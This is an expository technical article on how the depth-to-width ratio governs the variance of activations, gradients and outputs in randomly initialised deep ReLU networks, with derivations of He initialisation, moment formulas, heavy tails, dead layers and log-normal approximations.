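# How the ratio of depth to width shapes deep ReLU networks at initialisation

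## Random ReLU networks and the start of training

The depth-to-width ratio of a neural network is its number of hidden layers divided by the number of neurons in each. In ReLU networks with random initial weights, this ratio largely determines how much the outputs and gradients vary between random draws of the weights. This variation matters because training starts from a single draw, and a network with an unlucky draw may hardly learn.

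### The network and its training

A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through an activation function. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is one of the most common: it leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero. In a fully connected network, every neuron receives the outputs of the whole layer before it. For $L$ hidden layers of widths $n_1, \dots, n_L$ and an input $x$ of $n_0$ numbers, the recursion is

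$$a^{(0)} = x, \qquad z^{(\ell)} = W^{(\ell)} a^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell)}, \qquad a^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad \ell = 1, \dots, L,$$

and the output is $W^{(L+1)} a^{(L)} + b^{(L+1)}$. The matrices $W$ hold the weights and the vectors $b$ the biases. The entries of $z$ are the pre-activations and those of $a$ the activations. Depth means the number of hidden layers, $L$, so a network of depth $L$ has $L+1$ weight matrices. When all hidden layers have the same width, that width is $n$.

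Before training, each weight is drawn independently from a distribution symmetric about zero, usually a Gaussian. The weights need to be random because if they all started at the same value, the neurons in a layer would receive the same gradient and remain copies of one another. Random weights are enough to make the neurons differ, so the biases can all start at zero, which is standard practice according to *Optimal Initialization in Depth* (Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle, 2026).

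Training then adjusts the weights. The loss $C$ is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training data. Each gradient step, $W \leftarrow W - \eta\, \partial C/\partial W$, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. Gradient descent repeats this many times, and an epoch is one pass through the training data.

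### Why the weight variance is 2/n

A natural requirement for choosing the size of the random weights is that a signal should neither shrink nor grow as it passes through the layers. Let $M_\ell = \|a^{(\ell)}\|^2 / n_\ell$ be the mean squared activation in layer $\ell$. Suppose the activations of layer $\ell-1$ are fixed and each weight has variance $\sigma^2$. The weights are independent with mean zero, so the cross terms in the square of the weighted sum average to zero, and a pre-activation in layer $\ell$ has mean square $\sigma^2 n_{\ell-1} M_{\ell-1}$.

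ReLU then acts on that pre-activation. Flipping the sign of every weight into a neuron flips the sign of its pre-activation, and the flipped weights are exactly as likely as the originals. Positive and negative values therefore contribute equally to the mean square, and ReLU wipes out the negative half:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[M_\ell \,\big|\, a^{(\ell-1)}\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2\, n_{\ell-1}\, M_{\ell-1}.$$

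The right-hand side equals $M_{\ell-1}$ when $\sigma^2 = 2/n_{\ell-1}$. The factor of 2 compensates for ReLU setting negative inputs to zero. Without an activation function, the right variance would be $1/n_{\ell-1}$.

This is He initialisation, derived in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) to correct an earlier rule by Glorot and Bengio. The earlier rule, often called Xavier initialisation, treats the activations as linear and gives a weight variance of $1/n$ when all widths are equal. The He derivation assumes that activations within a layer are independent, which is false at finite width because they all depend on the same earlier layers. The sign-flipping argument, from *How to Start Training* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2018), doesn't need this assumption and holds at any width. Non-zero random biases would add half their variance to the average at each layer, so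 the balanced choice for ReLU also has zero biases.

A small error in the variance compounds. If the weights have $\kappa$ times the He variance, the average becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[M_L] = \kappa^L M_0,$$

which decays exponentially with depth for $\kappa < 1$ and grows exponentially for $\kappa > 1$. The Xavier rule has $\kappa = \tfrac12$, so after 30 layers the mean square is about a billionth of what went in. Even a modest slip does damage. In 2018 the He option in Keras, a popular software library, cut the Gaussian off at two standard deviations, which leaves about 77% of the intended variance. Over 100 layers that shrinks the mean square by a factor of roughly a hundred billion.

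Hanin and Rolnick tested whether this affects learning on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They made each network as wide as it was deep, so the depth-to-width ratio stayed at one as the depth changed. Under the rules that preserve the average length, networks began to learn quickly, and a network of depth 100 began sooner than one of depth 10. Rules with the wrong variance did worse as depth increased. Each training result averages only five runs, but the differences between the rules follow the predicted growth and decay.

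### Vanishing and exploding gradients

The gradient for a single weight has a simple form, which Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, state as follows for a general activation function. For the weight from neuron $j$ in layer $\ell-1$ to neuron $i$ in layer $\ell$,

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial W^{(\ell)}_{ij}} = \delta^{(\ell)}_i\, a^{(\ell-1)}_j, \qquad \delta^{(\ell)}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}'\big(z^{(\ell)}_i\big) \sum_k W^{(\ell+1)}_{ki}\, \delta^{(\ell+1)}_k .$$

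The activation $a_j$ comes from the forward pass through the layers before the weight. The backward factor $\delta_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the pre-activation $z_i$, computed backward from the output through the layers after the weight. Together the two factors depend on every layer, so depth affects the gradient of a first-layer weight as much as that of a last-layer weight.

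The backward recursion closely resembles the forward one. The slope $\mathrm{ReLU}'$ is 1 for a neuron with positive input and 0 otherwise, so about half the terms vanish at each layer, and weights of variance $2/n$ make up for the loss again. (Strictly, the backward pass needs 2 divided by the number of neurons a layer feeds into, not the number that feed into it. He and colleagues point out that either choice will do, because over the whole network the discrepancy comes to a ratio of two widths and does not build up with depth.)

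If the weight variance is wrong by a factor of $\kappa$, every weight is multiplied by $\sqrt{\kappa}$. Scaling the input of a ReLU by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor, so the derivative of the network's output with respect to any one weight, in any layer, is multiplied by exactly $\kappa^{L/2}$. For $L = 30$, that is about 1/33,000 when $\kappa = \tfrac12$ and about 33,000 when $\kappa = 2$.

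These are vanishing and exploding gradients. A vanishing gradient makes the step so small that the weight stays near its random starting value. An exploding gradient changes the weight so much that the step amounts to drawing it again at random. The problem first drew attention in recurrent networks, which apply the same weight matrix repeatedly. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012), following work by Bengio and colleagues in 1994, compares the effect to a long product of ordinary numbers, which can likewise shrink to zero or grow to infinity.

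He and colleagues saw the difference in image classifiers built mostly from convolutional layers, in which each neuron responds to a small patch of the image. Networks with 22 layers trained under both their rule and Xavier initialisation, though the error began to fall earlier under their rule. With 30 layers, only the networks using their rule trained; under Xavier initialisation the gradients shrank and learning stalled completely. They also calculated the effect of drawing the weights with a fixed standard deviation of 0.01, then a common choice, in one 10-layer convolutional network. The gradient becomes about 17,000 times smaller than under their rule by the time it has travelled from the tenth layer back to the second.

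### The average and the single network

He initialisation fixes the average of $M_\ell$ over random networks. In the infinite-width limit, depth stays fixed while every width goes to infinity. Since $M_\ell$ is itself an average over the neurons of a layer, the law of large numbers then implies that every network has exactly the average length at every layer. Each output is a sum of many small random terms, so it follows a Gaussian distribution, and the outputs for several inputs are jointly Gaussian. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits Neal with showing this in 1996 for one hidden layer. Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, proved it for any fixed depth and very general weight distributions. Neurons in the same layer depend on one another through the earlier layers, and the delicate step in the proof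 is showing that this dependence becomes too weak to matter as the widths grow.

Define the squared-length ratio $X = M_L/M_0$ as the mean squared activation at the last hidden layer divided by that at the input. Under He initialisation, the average of $X$ over random draws is exactly 1 at every depth and width. But training starts from a single draw of a finite-width and sometimes deep network, so it also matters how far $X$ is from 1 in one random network.

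The signal in a typical random network can shrink a lot with depth even when the average over networks stays constant. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, gives a toy example in which each layer multiplies some quantity by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The mean stays at 1, but most sequences contain about as many of one factor as of the other, and $1.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$, so a typical value after 100 layers is about 0.6. A few sequences with many factors of 1.1 keep the mean at 1. Random layers of finite width behave in much the same way. Kogler and colleagues give an extreme case, a network only two neurons wide with leaky ReLU, a variant that scales down negative inputs (to a tenth, in their example). Under He initialisation the mean squared length stays constant, but in a typical deep network the length falls to about 44% of its previous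 value at each layer.

Shrinkage that is the same in every draw would matter little, because a different learning rate could make up for it. Variation is harder to correct. Hanin (2018), in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, argues that if the derivatives vary wildly from one draw to the next, no learning rate chosen in advance will suit a typical network. They may also vary wildly within a single draw, and then any one learning rate is too large for some weights and too small for others.

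The quantity that measures the problem is the depth-to-width ratio $L/n$. Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, treat it as the size of the correction to the infinite-width picture. That picture is a decent description as $L/n$ goes to zero and needs modest amendments while the ratio is small. Well above 1, networks are what Roberts and Yaida call "overly deep", and the fluctuations between draws are too large for their approach to work at all. When the hidden layers differ in width, the reciprocal-width sum takes the place of the ratio:

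$$S = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{1}{n_\ell},$$

which equals $L/n$ when all the widths are equal. Narrow layers dominate it. Three layers of 100 neurons contribute 0.03 in total, and a single layer of 10 contributes 0.1. For a given depth and a given total number of neurons, $S$ is smallest when every layer has the same width.

The infinite-width limit misses all of this because it holds depth fixed as width grows, which sends $L/n$ to zero. In the joint limit, depth and width instead grow together at a constant ratio. This limit is much less well understood, and *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) describes it as largely open, especially for ReLU networks with more than one input. Schoenholz and colleagues had earlier seen signs of the problem when they measured gradients in random networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons, a ratio of 0.8, at various weight variances. Infinite-width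 theory predicted well how fast the gradients grew or shrank, except near the critical variance that should hold them steady. Schoenholz and colleagues attributed the discrepancy mainly to finite size.

### What counts as trainable

Trainability means whether gradient descent brings a network above chance (about 10% on MNIST, which has ten digits) within a stated budget of steps. This definition follows Hanin and Rolnick, who separate obstacles that keep a network at chance from those that arise later, such as overfitting. They measure how many epochs a network needs to reach 20% accuracy on MNIST, with a limit of 100 epochs. Schoenholz and colleagues instead fix the number of steps and measure accuracy, after as few as 200 steps in one experiment and after 14,000 in another. The definition has to include the budget because a network still at chance after 200 steps may only be learning slowly.

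A failed network is easy to recognise when its accuracy is very low. In one of Caesar's tests, networks with the S-shaped tanh activation and a weight variance that was much too small ended with a mean accuracy of 0.1135. This is the share of ones in the MNIST test set, and therefore the accuracy of a network that labels every image "one".

A trainable network can still have poor final accuracy. The 30-layer network of He and colleagues was trainable, but its first guess was wrong on 38.6% of test images, against 33.8% for a 14-layer network. Caesar's He-initialised ReLU networks of width 64 reached a mean accuracy of 0.91 at depth 32 and 0.49 at depth 96, both after two epochs. A network at 0.49 is far above chance and so counts as trainable, but it is too inaccurate to be useful.

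## Exact results for one input

For Gaussian weights and zero biases, an exact formula gives the spread of the squared-length ratio $X$ between random draws at any depth and width. It follows because each layer multiplies the mean squared activation by a random factor that is independent of the other layers' factors.

### Each layer is a random factor

Fix the activations of layer $\ell-1$ and draw the weights into layer $\ell$ under He initialisation. Each pre-activation $z_i$ is a weighted sum of independent Gaussians, so it is also Gaussian, with mean zero and variance

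$$\frac{2}{n_{\ell-1}}\,\|a^{(\ell-1)}\|^2 = 2M_{\ell-1}.$$

Neurons in the same layer have separate weights, so their pre-activations are independent. This means that $z_i = \sqrt{2M_{\ell-1}}\; g_i$, where $g_1, \dots, g_{n_\ell}$ are independent standard Gaussians. ReLU preserves positive factors, so the common factor comes outside:

$$M_\ell = M_{\ell-1}\, F_\ell, \qquad F_\ell = \frac{1}{n_\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{n_\ell} 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(g_i)^2 .$$

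The distribution of $F_\ell$ is the same whatever the activations of layer $\ell-1$ were. Therefore $X = F_1 F_2 \cdots F_L$ is a product of independent factors.

A standard Gaussian has mean square 1 and mean fourth power 3, and ReLU removes half of each. So $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(g)^2$ has mean $2 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 1$ and mean square $4 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot 3 = 6$, which makes its variance 5. Averaging over $n_\ell$ independent neurons divides the variance by $n_\ell$:

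$$\mathbb{E}[F_\ell] = 1, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[F_\ell] = \frac{5}{n_\ell}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[F_\ell^2] = 1 + \frac{5}{n_\ell}.$$

The average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages, so

$$\mathbb{E}[X] = 1, \qquad \mathbb{E}[X^2] = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(1 + \frac{5}{n_\ell}\Big) \approx e^{5S}.$$

The exponential is an upper limit, and the product comes close to it when the layers are wide. For equal widths, $\mathbb{E}[X^2]$ takes these values:

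| $L/n$ | $n = 10$ | $n = 100$ | $n = 1000$ | $e^{5L/n}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.50 | 1.63 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 0.5 | 7.59 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 12.2 |
| 1 | 57.7 | 132 | 147 | 148 |

At a width of 100 or more, the ratio $L/n$ nearly determines the variance of $X$, which is $\mathbb{E}[X^2] - 1$. In a network 100 neurons wide, $X$ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.8 at 10 layers and over 11 at 100 layers.

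The constant 5 has two sources. About half of the neurons in a layer are on for a given input, and variation in that number from draw to draw contributes 1. The random sizes of the pre-activations of the neurons that are on contribute the other 4. A network without activation functions has only the random sizes, averaged over all $n$ neurons instead of about half of them, and its constant is 2. More generally, *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (Hanin and Nica, 2018) shows that if each neuron were on with probability $p$ and the weights were scaled up to compensate, the constant would be $3/p - 1$.

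Depth and width enter as a ratio because the logarithm of $X$ is a sum of $L$ independent terms, each with a mean and a variance of order $1/n$. The sum therefore has a mean and a variance of order $L/n$. Hanin makes this argument for networks without activation functions in the *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023).

*Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths* (2019) derives the same constant differently, by tracking the leading departure from Gaussian behaviour from one layer to the next. For ReLU with a single input, each hidden layer adds $5/n_\ell$ to this departure, measured relative to the squared variance, for a total of $5S$. This equals $\prod(1+5/n_\ell) - 1$ to first order when $S$ is small.

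The derivation depends on ReLU's scaling property. *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (2022) notes that a similarly simple method gives the full distribution at one input, for any widths, whenever the activation function has this property. Leaky ReLU has it, but tanh does not, so a tanh layer's factor depends on the length of its input.

The Gaussian assumption matters less. For zero biases and any symmetric weight distribution, Hanin and Rolnick derive

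$$\mathrm{Var}\big[M_\ell \,\big|\, a^{(\ell-1)}\big] = \frac{1}{n_\ell}\left(5M_{\ell-1}^2 + \frac{2(\tilde\mu_4 - 3)}{n_{\ell-1}^2}\sum_j \big(a_j^{(\ell-1)}\big)^4\right),$$

where $\tilde\mu_4$ is the fourth moment of a weight divided by its squared variance. It equals 3 for a Gaussian, which removes the extra term, and 1.8 for a uniform distribution. In a hidden layer of 100 neurons, uniform weights lower the 5 by only about 3%. The correction can be larger in the first layer if a few input numbers are much bigger than the rest.

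### Why the Jacobian behaves the same way

Gradients depend on derivatives as well as activations. For a given input, let $D^{(\ell)}$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron of layer $\ell$ that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The Jacobian from the input to the last hidden layer is then

$$J = D^{(L)} W^{(L)} \cdots D^{(1)} W^{(1)} .$$

With zero biases, $a^{(L)} = Jx$, so the result for $X$ covers the Jacobian in the direction of the input. For another direction $u$, the on/off pattern could be correlated with the size of $W^{(\ell)}u$, because the weights that multiply $u$ also determine, together with $x$, which neurons are on.

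This correlation disappears for symmetric weights, by the same sign-flipping argument that gave the He variance. Flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights switches it between on and off but doesn't change the square of its response to any other vector. So the neuron is on with probability one half, whatever that squared response is.

Hanin and Nica extend the argument to all layers at once. They multiply the rows and columns of every weight matrix by random signs, which leaves the distribution of the network unchanged. For any given weights, each on/off pattern arises from an equal share of the sign choices, so all patterns are equally likely. Independent fair coin flips can therefore replace the diagonal entries of the matrices $D^{(\ell)}$. The resulting product has the same distribution as the true Jacobian, apart from random output signs, which do not affect lengths.

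The argument needs a weight distribution that is symmetric about zero and gives no single value a positive probability. *Some Theoretical Results on Layerwise Effective Dimension Oscillations* (2025) has the corresponding result for activations in networks with Gaussian weights and no biases. For one input, each neuron is active with probability 1/2, independently of the other neurons in its layer and in other layers.

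With Gaussian weights, it follows that for every unit vector $u$,

$$\frac{n_0}{n_L}\,\|Ju\|^2 \;\overset{d}{=}\; \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{2}{n_\ell}\,\chi^2_{K_\ell}, \qquad K_\ell \sim \mathrm{Binomial}\big(n_\ell, \tfrac12\big).$$

Here $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as", $K_\ell$ is the number of active neurons, and $\chi^2_K$ is the sum of the squares of $K$ independent standard Gaussians. The factors are the $F_\ell$ above, so the Jacobian in any direction has the mean and variance of $X$. Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021), in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, use this form and point out that the distribution is the same at every input and in every direction. The result also holds with random biases, which change the activations but not the statistics of the Jacobian.

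Hanin and colleagues apply this result to a curve of inputs to find the length of the corresponding output curve. The average output length is an average of $\|Ju\|$ along the curve, so the distribution at one point is enough. The mean of $\sqrt{F_\ell}$ is about $1 - 5/(8n_\ell)$, so the average length shrinks with depth roughly as $e^{-5S/8}$. Earlier work had concluded that it grows exponentially. Hanin and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to a missing factor of 2 in a published theorem, and the researchers who published it confirmed the error.

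### Moments as sums over paths

Hanin had obtained the statistics of individual Jacobian entries by counting paths. A path starts at an input, passes through one neuron in each hidden layer and ends at an output. By the chain rule, the derivative $Z_{pq}$ of output $q$ with respect to input $p$ is a sum over all the paths between them. Each path contributes the product of its weights if all its neurons are on, and zero otherwise. Hanin applies ReLU to the outputs too, so the product below runs over $L+1$ layers. For any even power,

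$$\mathbb{E}\big[Z_{pq}^{2K}\big] = \sum_{\Gamma}\prod_{j=1}^{L+1} \Big(\tfrac12\Big)^{|\Gamma(j)|} \prod_{\alpha,\beta} \mu^{(j)}_{|\Gamma_{\alpha\beta}(j)|} .$$

The sum is over ordered lists $\Gamma$ of $2K$ paths from $p$ to $q$. $|\Gamma(j)|$ is the number of different neurons that the paths use in layer $j$, and each of these neurons contributes a factor of one half, the chance that it is on. $|\Gamma_{\alpha\beta}(j)|$ is the number of paths that use the weight from neuron $\alpha$ to neuron $\beta$, and $\mu^{(j)}_r$ is the $r$-th moment of a weight in layer $j$. The formula is exact for any finite widths and any symmetric weight distribution with the required moments.

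Odd moments of a symmetric distribution are zero, so only lists of paths that use every weight an even number of times contribute. For the second moment ($K = 1$), the two paths must coincide. There are $n_1 n_2 \cdots n_L$ such paths, and each contributes $\prod_{j=0}^{L} 1/n_j$, so $\mathbb{E}[Z_{pq}^2] = 1/n_0$ at every depth.

For the fourth moment, the four paths combine into two pairs, which amounts to two paths chosen at random. In a hidden layer of width $n$ they meet at the same neuron with probability $1/n$. With Gaussian weights, a meeting multiplies the contribution by 6: a factor of 2 because one neuron has to be on instead of two, and a factor of 3 because four Gaussian terms can pair up in three ways. The average factor for the layer is $(1 - 1/n) + 6/n = 1 + 5/n$, the same as before. The paths always meet at the output, which adds one more 6:

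$$\mathbb{E}\big[Z_{pq}^4\big] = \frac{6}{n_0^2}\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(1 + \frac{5}{n_\ell}\Big).$$

Higher moments involve more paths, which have more chances to meet. Hanin and Nica show that, for wide layers, the $k$-th moment of the squared length is approximately $\exp\big(\tfrac{5}{2}k(k-1)S\big)$, which matches the moments of a log-normal variable. The fourth moment of $X$ therefore grows like $e^{30S}$, while its mean stays at 1.

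For general symmetric weights, Hanin's theorem gives bounds instead of an exact value:

$$\frac{2}{n_0^2}\,e^{S/2} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[Z_{pq}^4\big] \;\le\; \frac{6\tilde\mu_4}{n_0^2}\,e^{6\tilde\mu_4 S},$$

with $\tilde\mu_4$ the largest value in any layer. For Gaussian weights the exponents are $S/2$ and $18S$, on either side of the true value of about $5S$. The bounds are too loose to predict the size of the fluctuations, but they prove that the fluctuations grow exponentially in $S$ and that no choice of independent symmetric weights with the He variance avoids this.

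### Across draws and within one draw

Hanin uses these results to define the exploding and vanishing gradient problem in two ways, with names borrowed from statistical physics. Both definitions apply to a family of networks of increasing depth, with $Z_{pq}^2$ scaled to have mean 1.

- **Annealed**: the variance or a higher moment of $Z_{pq}^2$ over random draws grows without limit as depth increases.
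- **Quenched**: the variance of $Z_{pq}^2$ over all the input-output pairs of a single network, averaged over draws, grows without limit.

The annealed problem defeats a learning rate chosen in advance, and the quenched problem is meant to defeat even one chosen for the particular draw. Hanin proves that a family has either problem exactly when it has the other, and that it avoids both if and only if

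$$\sum_{j=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n_j} < \infty .$$

The quenched result is weaker than it looks because it measures absolute spread, so a few draws with a very large Jacobian can dominate the average. In a network with Gaussian weights and a single output, the Jacobian's entries are, by the coin-flip argument, independent Gaussians with the same scale, given the later layers and the on/off pattern. Their spread relative to that scale is the same at any depth. The average variance within a draw still grows exponentially with $S$, but only because the scale varies so much between draws. In this case, a learning rate adjusted to the draw would deal with the variation among the entries.

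Differences between layers are harder to correct this way. The mean squared activation $M_\ell$ is a running product of random factors, so it drifts from layer to layer. Hanin and Rolnick prove that the variance of $M_1, \dots, M_L$ across the layers of one network, averaged over random initialisations, is also exponential in $S$. Each weight's gradient has an activation from the previous layer as a factor, so the drift also affects the gradients.

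### Keeping the sum bounded

No fixed width satisfies the condition on the sum. At a width of 1,000, $S$ reaches 1 at 1,000 layers and keeps growing. Widths of $n_j = j$ also fail, because $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \cdots$ diverges, though slowly. Widths of $n_j = j^2$ satisfy the condition, since their reciprocals add up to about 1.64. Alternatively, the width of every layer can increase with the total depth $L$. If every layer has width $cL$, $S$ stays at $1/c$.

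The advantage of equal widths, for a fixed depth and a fixed total of $N$ hidden neurons, follows from a standard inequality. The harmonic mean of a set of positive numbers never exceeds their arithmetic mean, so

$$\frac{L}{S} \le \frac{N}{L}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad S \ge \frac{L^2}{N},$$

with equality only when all the widths are the same. A network of 100 layers whose widths run from 1 to 100 has 5,050 hidden neurons and $S \approx 5.2$. The same neurons spread evenly give $S \approx 2.0$. Hanin shows that equal widths are also best for a fixed number of weights, as long as the widths do not vary too much, because that number is then close to the sum of the squared widths.

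The order of the layers makes no difference, because the factors $1 + 5/n_\ell$ can be multiplied in any order. Different sets of widths with the same $S$ give similar but not identical results. Layers alternating between 30 and 10 neurons have the same $S$ as layers of 15, since $\tfrac1{30} + \tfrac1{10} = \tfrac2{15}$, but over each pair of layers the second moment grows by a factor of 1.75 in the alternating network and 1.78 in the uniform one. The gap is small even at these narrow widths, but it compounds with depth.

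### The exact distribution of the output

In *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021), Noci, Bachmann and colleagues derived the full probability density of the output for networks with Gaussian weights and no biases. *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property* (2021) also credits Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, who reached similar results at about the same time.

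The derivation splits the network by the number of neurons that are on in each layer. Once those numbers $r_1, \dots, r_L$ are fixed, the network behaves like a smaller one without activation functions, whose output comes from a product of Gaussian matrices. For an input of length 1 and a single output $f$, the density is

$$p(f) = \sum_{r_1=1}^{n_1}\cdots\sum_{r_L=1}^{n_L} q_r\; G\!\left(\frac{f^2}{2^{L+1}\sigma^2}\,\Big|\,0, \tfrac{r_1-1}{2}, \dots, \tfrac{r_L-1}{2}\right) + q_0\,\delta(f).$$

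Here $\sigma^2$ is the product of the weight variances of all $L+1$ weight matrices, and the $q_r$ are known constants that include the probability of each combination. The last term is a point mass at exactly zero. $G$ is a Meijer G-function, which in this case is an integral in the complex plane:

$$G(z \,|\, b_1, \dots, b_k) = \frac{1}{2\pi i}\int z^{-s}\,\prod_{j=1}^{k}\Gamma(b_j + s)\, ds .$$

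With the single parameter 0, the Meijer G-function is $e^{-z}$, which gives the Gaussian density of a network with no hidden layers. With two parameters, it can be written with a Bessel function. The formula for the density is exact, but it has too many terms to sum directly for large networks. Ten layers of 100 neurons give $10^{20}$ terms. Sampling the factors $F_\ell$ is far easier.

The output has heavy tails, meaning that very large values are more common than under a Gaussian of the same variance. A standard measure of this is the kurtosis, the fourth moment divided by the squared variance, which is 3 for any Gaussian. Given the last hidden layer, the output is Gaussian with a variance proportional to $X$, so its kurtosis is $3\,\mathbb{E}[X^2]/\mathbb{E}[X]^2$. For equal widths that gives

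$$3\left(1 + \frac{5}{n}\right)^{L},$$

which agrees with the result Noci and colleagues calculated from the density. At a width of 100 the kurtosis is 3.15 with one hidden layer and 34 with fifty.

In a deep, narrow network, most random draws of the weights give an output much closer to zero than the standard deviation suggests, and a few give a very large one. Changing the variance of the initial weights multiplies every output by the same constant, so it changes the output's average size but not its kurtosis, which depends only on the architecture.

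Far from zero, the G-functions decay roughly as $\exp(-c\,|f|^{2/(L+1)})$, with an exponent that depends only on depth. With one hidden layer, the decay is exponential in $|f|$, rather than in $f^2$ as for a Gaussian. Increasing the width doesn't change the exponent, but this form of decay then begins at larger $|f|$. In a wide network, values that large are too rare to matter.

Noci and colleagues studied Bayesian neural networks, in which the distribution of the random weights expresses what the modeller assumes before seeing any data. Choosing a wide, shallow network amounts to assuming Gaussian outputs, while choosing a deep, narrow one amounts to assuming outputs that are usually small and occasionally very large. Noci and colleagues suggest that heavy tails may be an important reason why finite networks perform better than their infinite-width counterparts. *Bayesian neural network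 unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property* also describes heavy tails as possibly beneficial, but neither paper tests the idea.

### Layers that switch off completely

The point mass at zero comes from dead layers. Each neuron is off with probability one half, independently of the others, so all $n$ neurons of a layer are off for a given input with probability $2^{-n}$. With zero biases, every later layer then receives only zeros, and the output is exactly zero. The chance that this happens somewhere in the network is

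$$q_0 = 1 - \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\big(1 - 2^{-n_\ell}\big).$$

The probability that every ReLU in at least one layer outputs zero for a given input is about 9% for 100 layers of width 10 and about 80% for 50 layers of width 5. For 100 layers of width 20 it falls to about 1 in 10,000, and it is negligible at the widths of most networks in use.

A dead layer also stops the network from learning from that input. Weights after the dead layer receive zero activations, and weights into or before it receive a zero backward signal, so every weight has a gradient of exactly zero. Random biases can make the output non-zero, because later layers add their own constants, but the Jacobian is still zero, with the same probability as in a network without biases.

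At a fixed width, a sufficiently deep network almost certainly has a dead layer, so $X$ is zero in nearly every draw even though its mean is still 1. At width 10, the first dead layer appears after 1,024 layers on average. $X$ has a positive probability of being zero at any finite width, so the average of $\log X$ is minus infinity. Formulas for the logarithm of the length therefore have to leave out draws with a dead layer.

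## Three approximations and where each holds

The product $X = F_1F_2\cdots F_L$ of the layer factors gives the squared-length ratio exactly, but its full distribution is awkward to work with, so we can use three simpler approximations. The log-normal law holds for wide layers, even when the depth grows in proportion to the width. The first-order expansion in $L/n$ holds when the depth is much smaller than the width. The Lyapunov exponent describes a network of fixed width, even a width of two, as its depth grows without limit.

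### The log-normal law

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, $\ln X = \sum_\ell \ln F_\ell$. Write $F_\ell = 1 + \Delta_\ell$, where $\Delta_\ell$ has mean 0 and variance $5/n$. In a wide layer $\Delta_\ell$ is small, so $\ln F_\ell \approx \Delta_\ell - \Delta_\ell^2/2$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\ln F_\ell] \approx -\frac{5}{2n}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[\ln F_\ell] \approx \frac{5}{n}.$$

The factor $F_\ell$ averages 1, but its logarithm has a negative mean, because the logarithm falls further for a factor below 1 than it rises for a factor equally far above 1. The $L$ terms are independent, so by the central limit theorem their sum is close to Gaussian:

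$$\ln X \;\approx\; \mathcal{N}\!\left(-\frac{5L}{2n},\; \frac{5L}{n}\right).$$

A variable whose logarithm is Gaussian has a log-normal distribution. If the logarithm has mean $m$ and variance $v$, the variable has mean $e^{m+v/2}$. Here $m = -v/2$, so the mean of $X$ stays at 1 as $v$ grows. For unequal widths, $S$ replaces $L/n$.

When the depth equals the width, $\ln X$ has mean −2.5 and standard deviation 2.2. The median of $X$ is about 0.08, and about two thirds of random draws fall between 0.009 and 0.77. The approximation gives the same numbers for 100 layers of 100 neurons and for 1,000 layers of 1,000 neurons.

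This argument relies on Gaussian weights, which make the layer factors independent. Hanin and Nica proved the law for every weight distribution that is symmetric about zero, has finite moments and gives no single value a positive probability. Their theorem concerns the squared length of $Ju$, the Jacobian applied to a fixed unit vector $u$, scaled to have mean 1. With zero biases and $u$ pointing along the input, this is $X$. They show that

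$$\sup_t \Big|\, \mathbb{P}(\ln X \le t) - \mathbb{P}\big(\mathcal{N}(-\tfrac{\beta}{2}, \beta) \le t\big) \Big| = O\!\left(\Big(\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{1}{n_\ell^2}\Big)^{1/5}\right), \qquad \beta = 5S + \frac{2(\tilde\mu_4 - 3)}{n_1}\sum_j u_j^4 .$$

The left side is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions. The constant in the $O$ stays bounded if $\beta$ stays within a fixed range that excludes zero.

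The weight distribution affects $\beta$ only through its fourth moment $\tilde\mu_4$ in the first layer. In later layers, the fourth moment's effect is of order $1/n^2$ per layer and is included in the error term. Uniform weights lower $\beta$ by at most $2.4/n_1$. In a network of 100 layers of 100 neurons, this is 0.024, compared with $5S = 5$.

The guaranteed rate of convergence is slow. For equal widths the sum of $1/n_\ell^2$ is $L/n^2$, so at a fixed ratio the error bound shrinks as $n^{-1/5}$, and halving it takes 32 times the width. At 100 layers of 100 neurons the expression in the bound equals 0.4, before the unknown constant. For Gaussian weights a direct calculation gives a much better picture. Keeping one more term for each layer factor,

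$$\mathbb{E}[\ln F_\ell] = -\frac{5}{2n} - \frac{49}{12n^2} + \dots, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[\ln F_\ell] = \frac{5}{n} + \frac{37}{2n^2} + \dots$$

At $L = n = 100$, $\ln X$ therefore has mean −2.54 instead of −2.50 and variance 5.2 instead of 5. Its skewness is about $-2.8/\sqrt{Ln}$, so it shrinks towards zero as the total number of neurons grows, not just the number of layers. With these corrections, the largest gap between the true and log-normal distributions is about 0.01.

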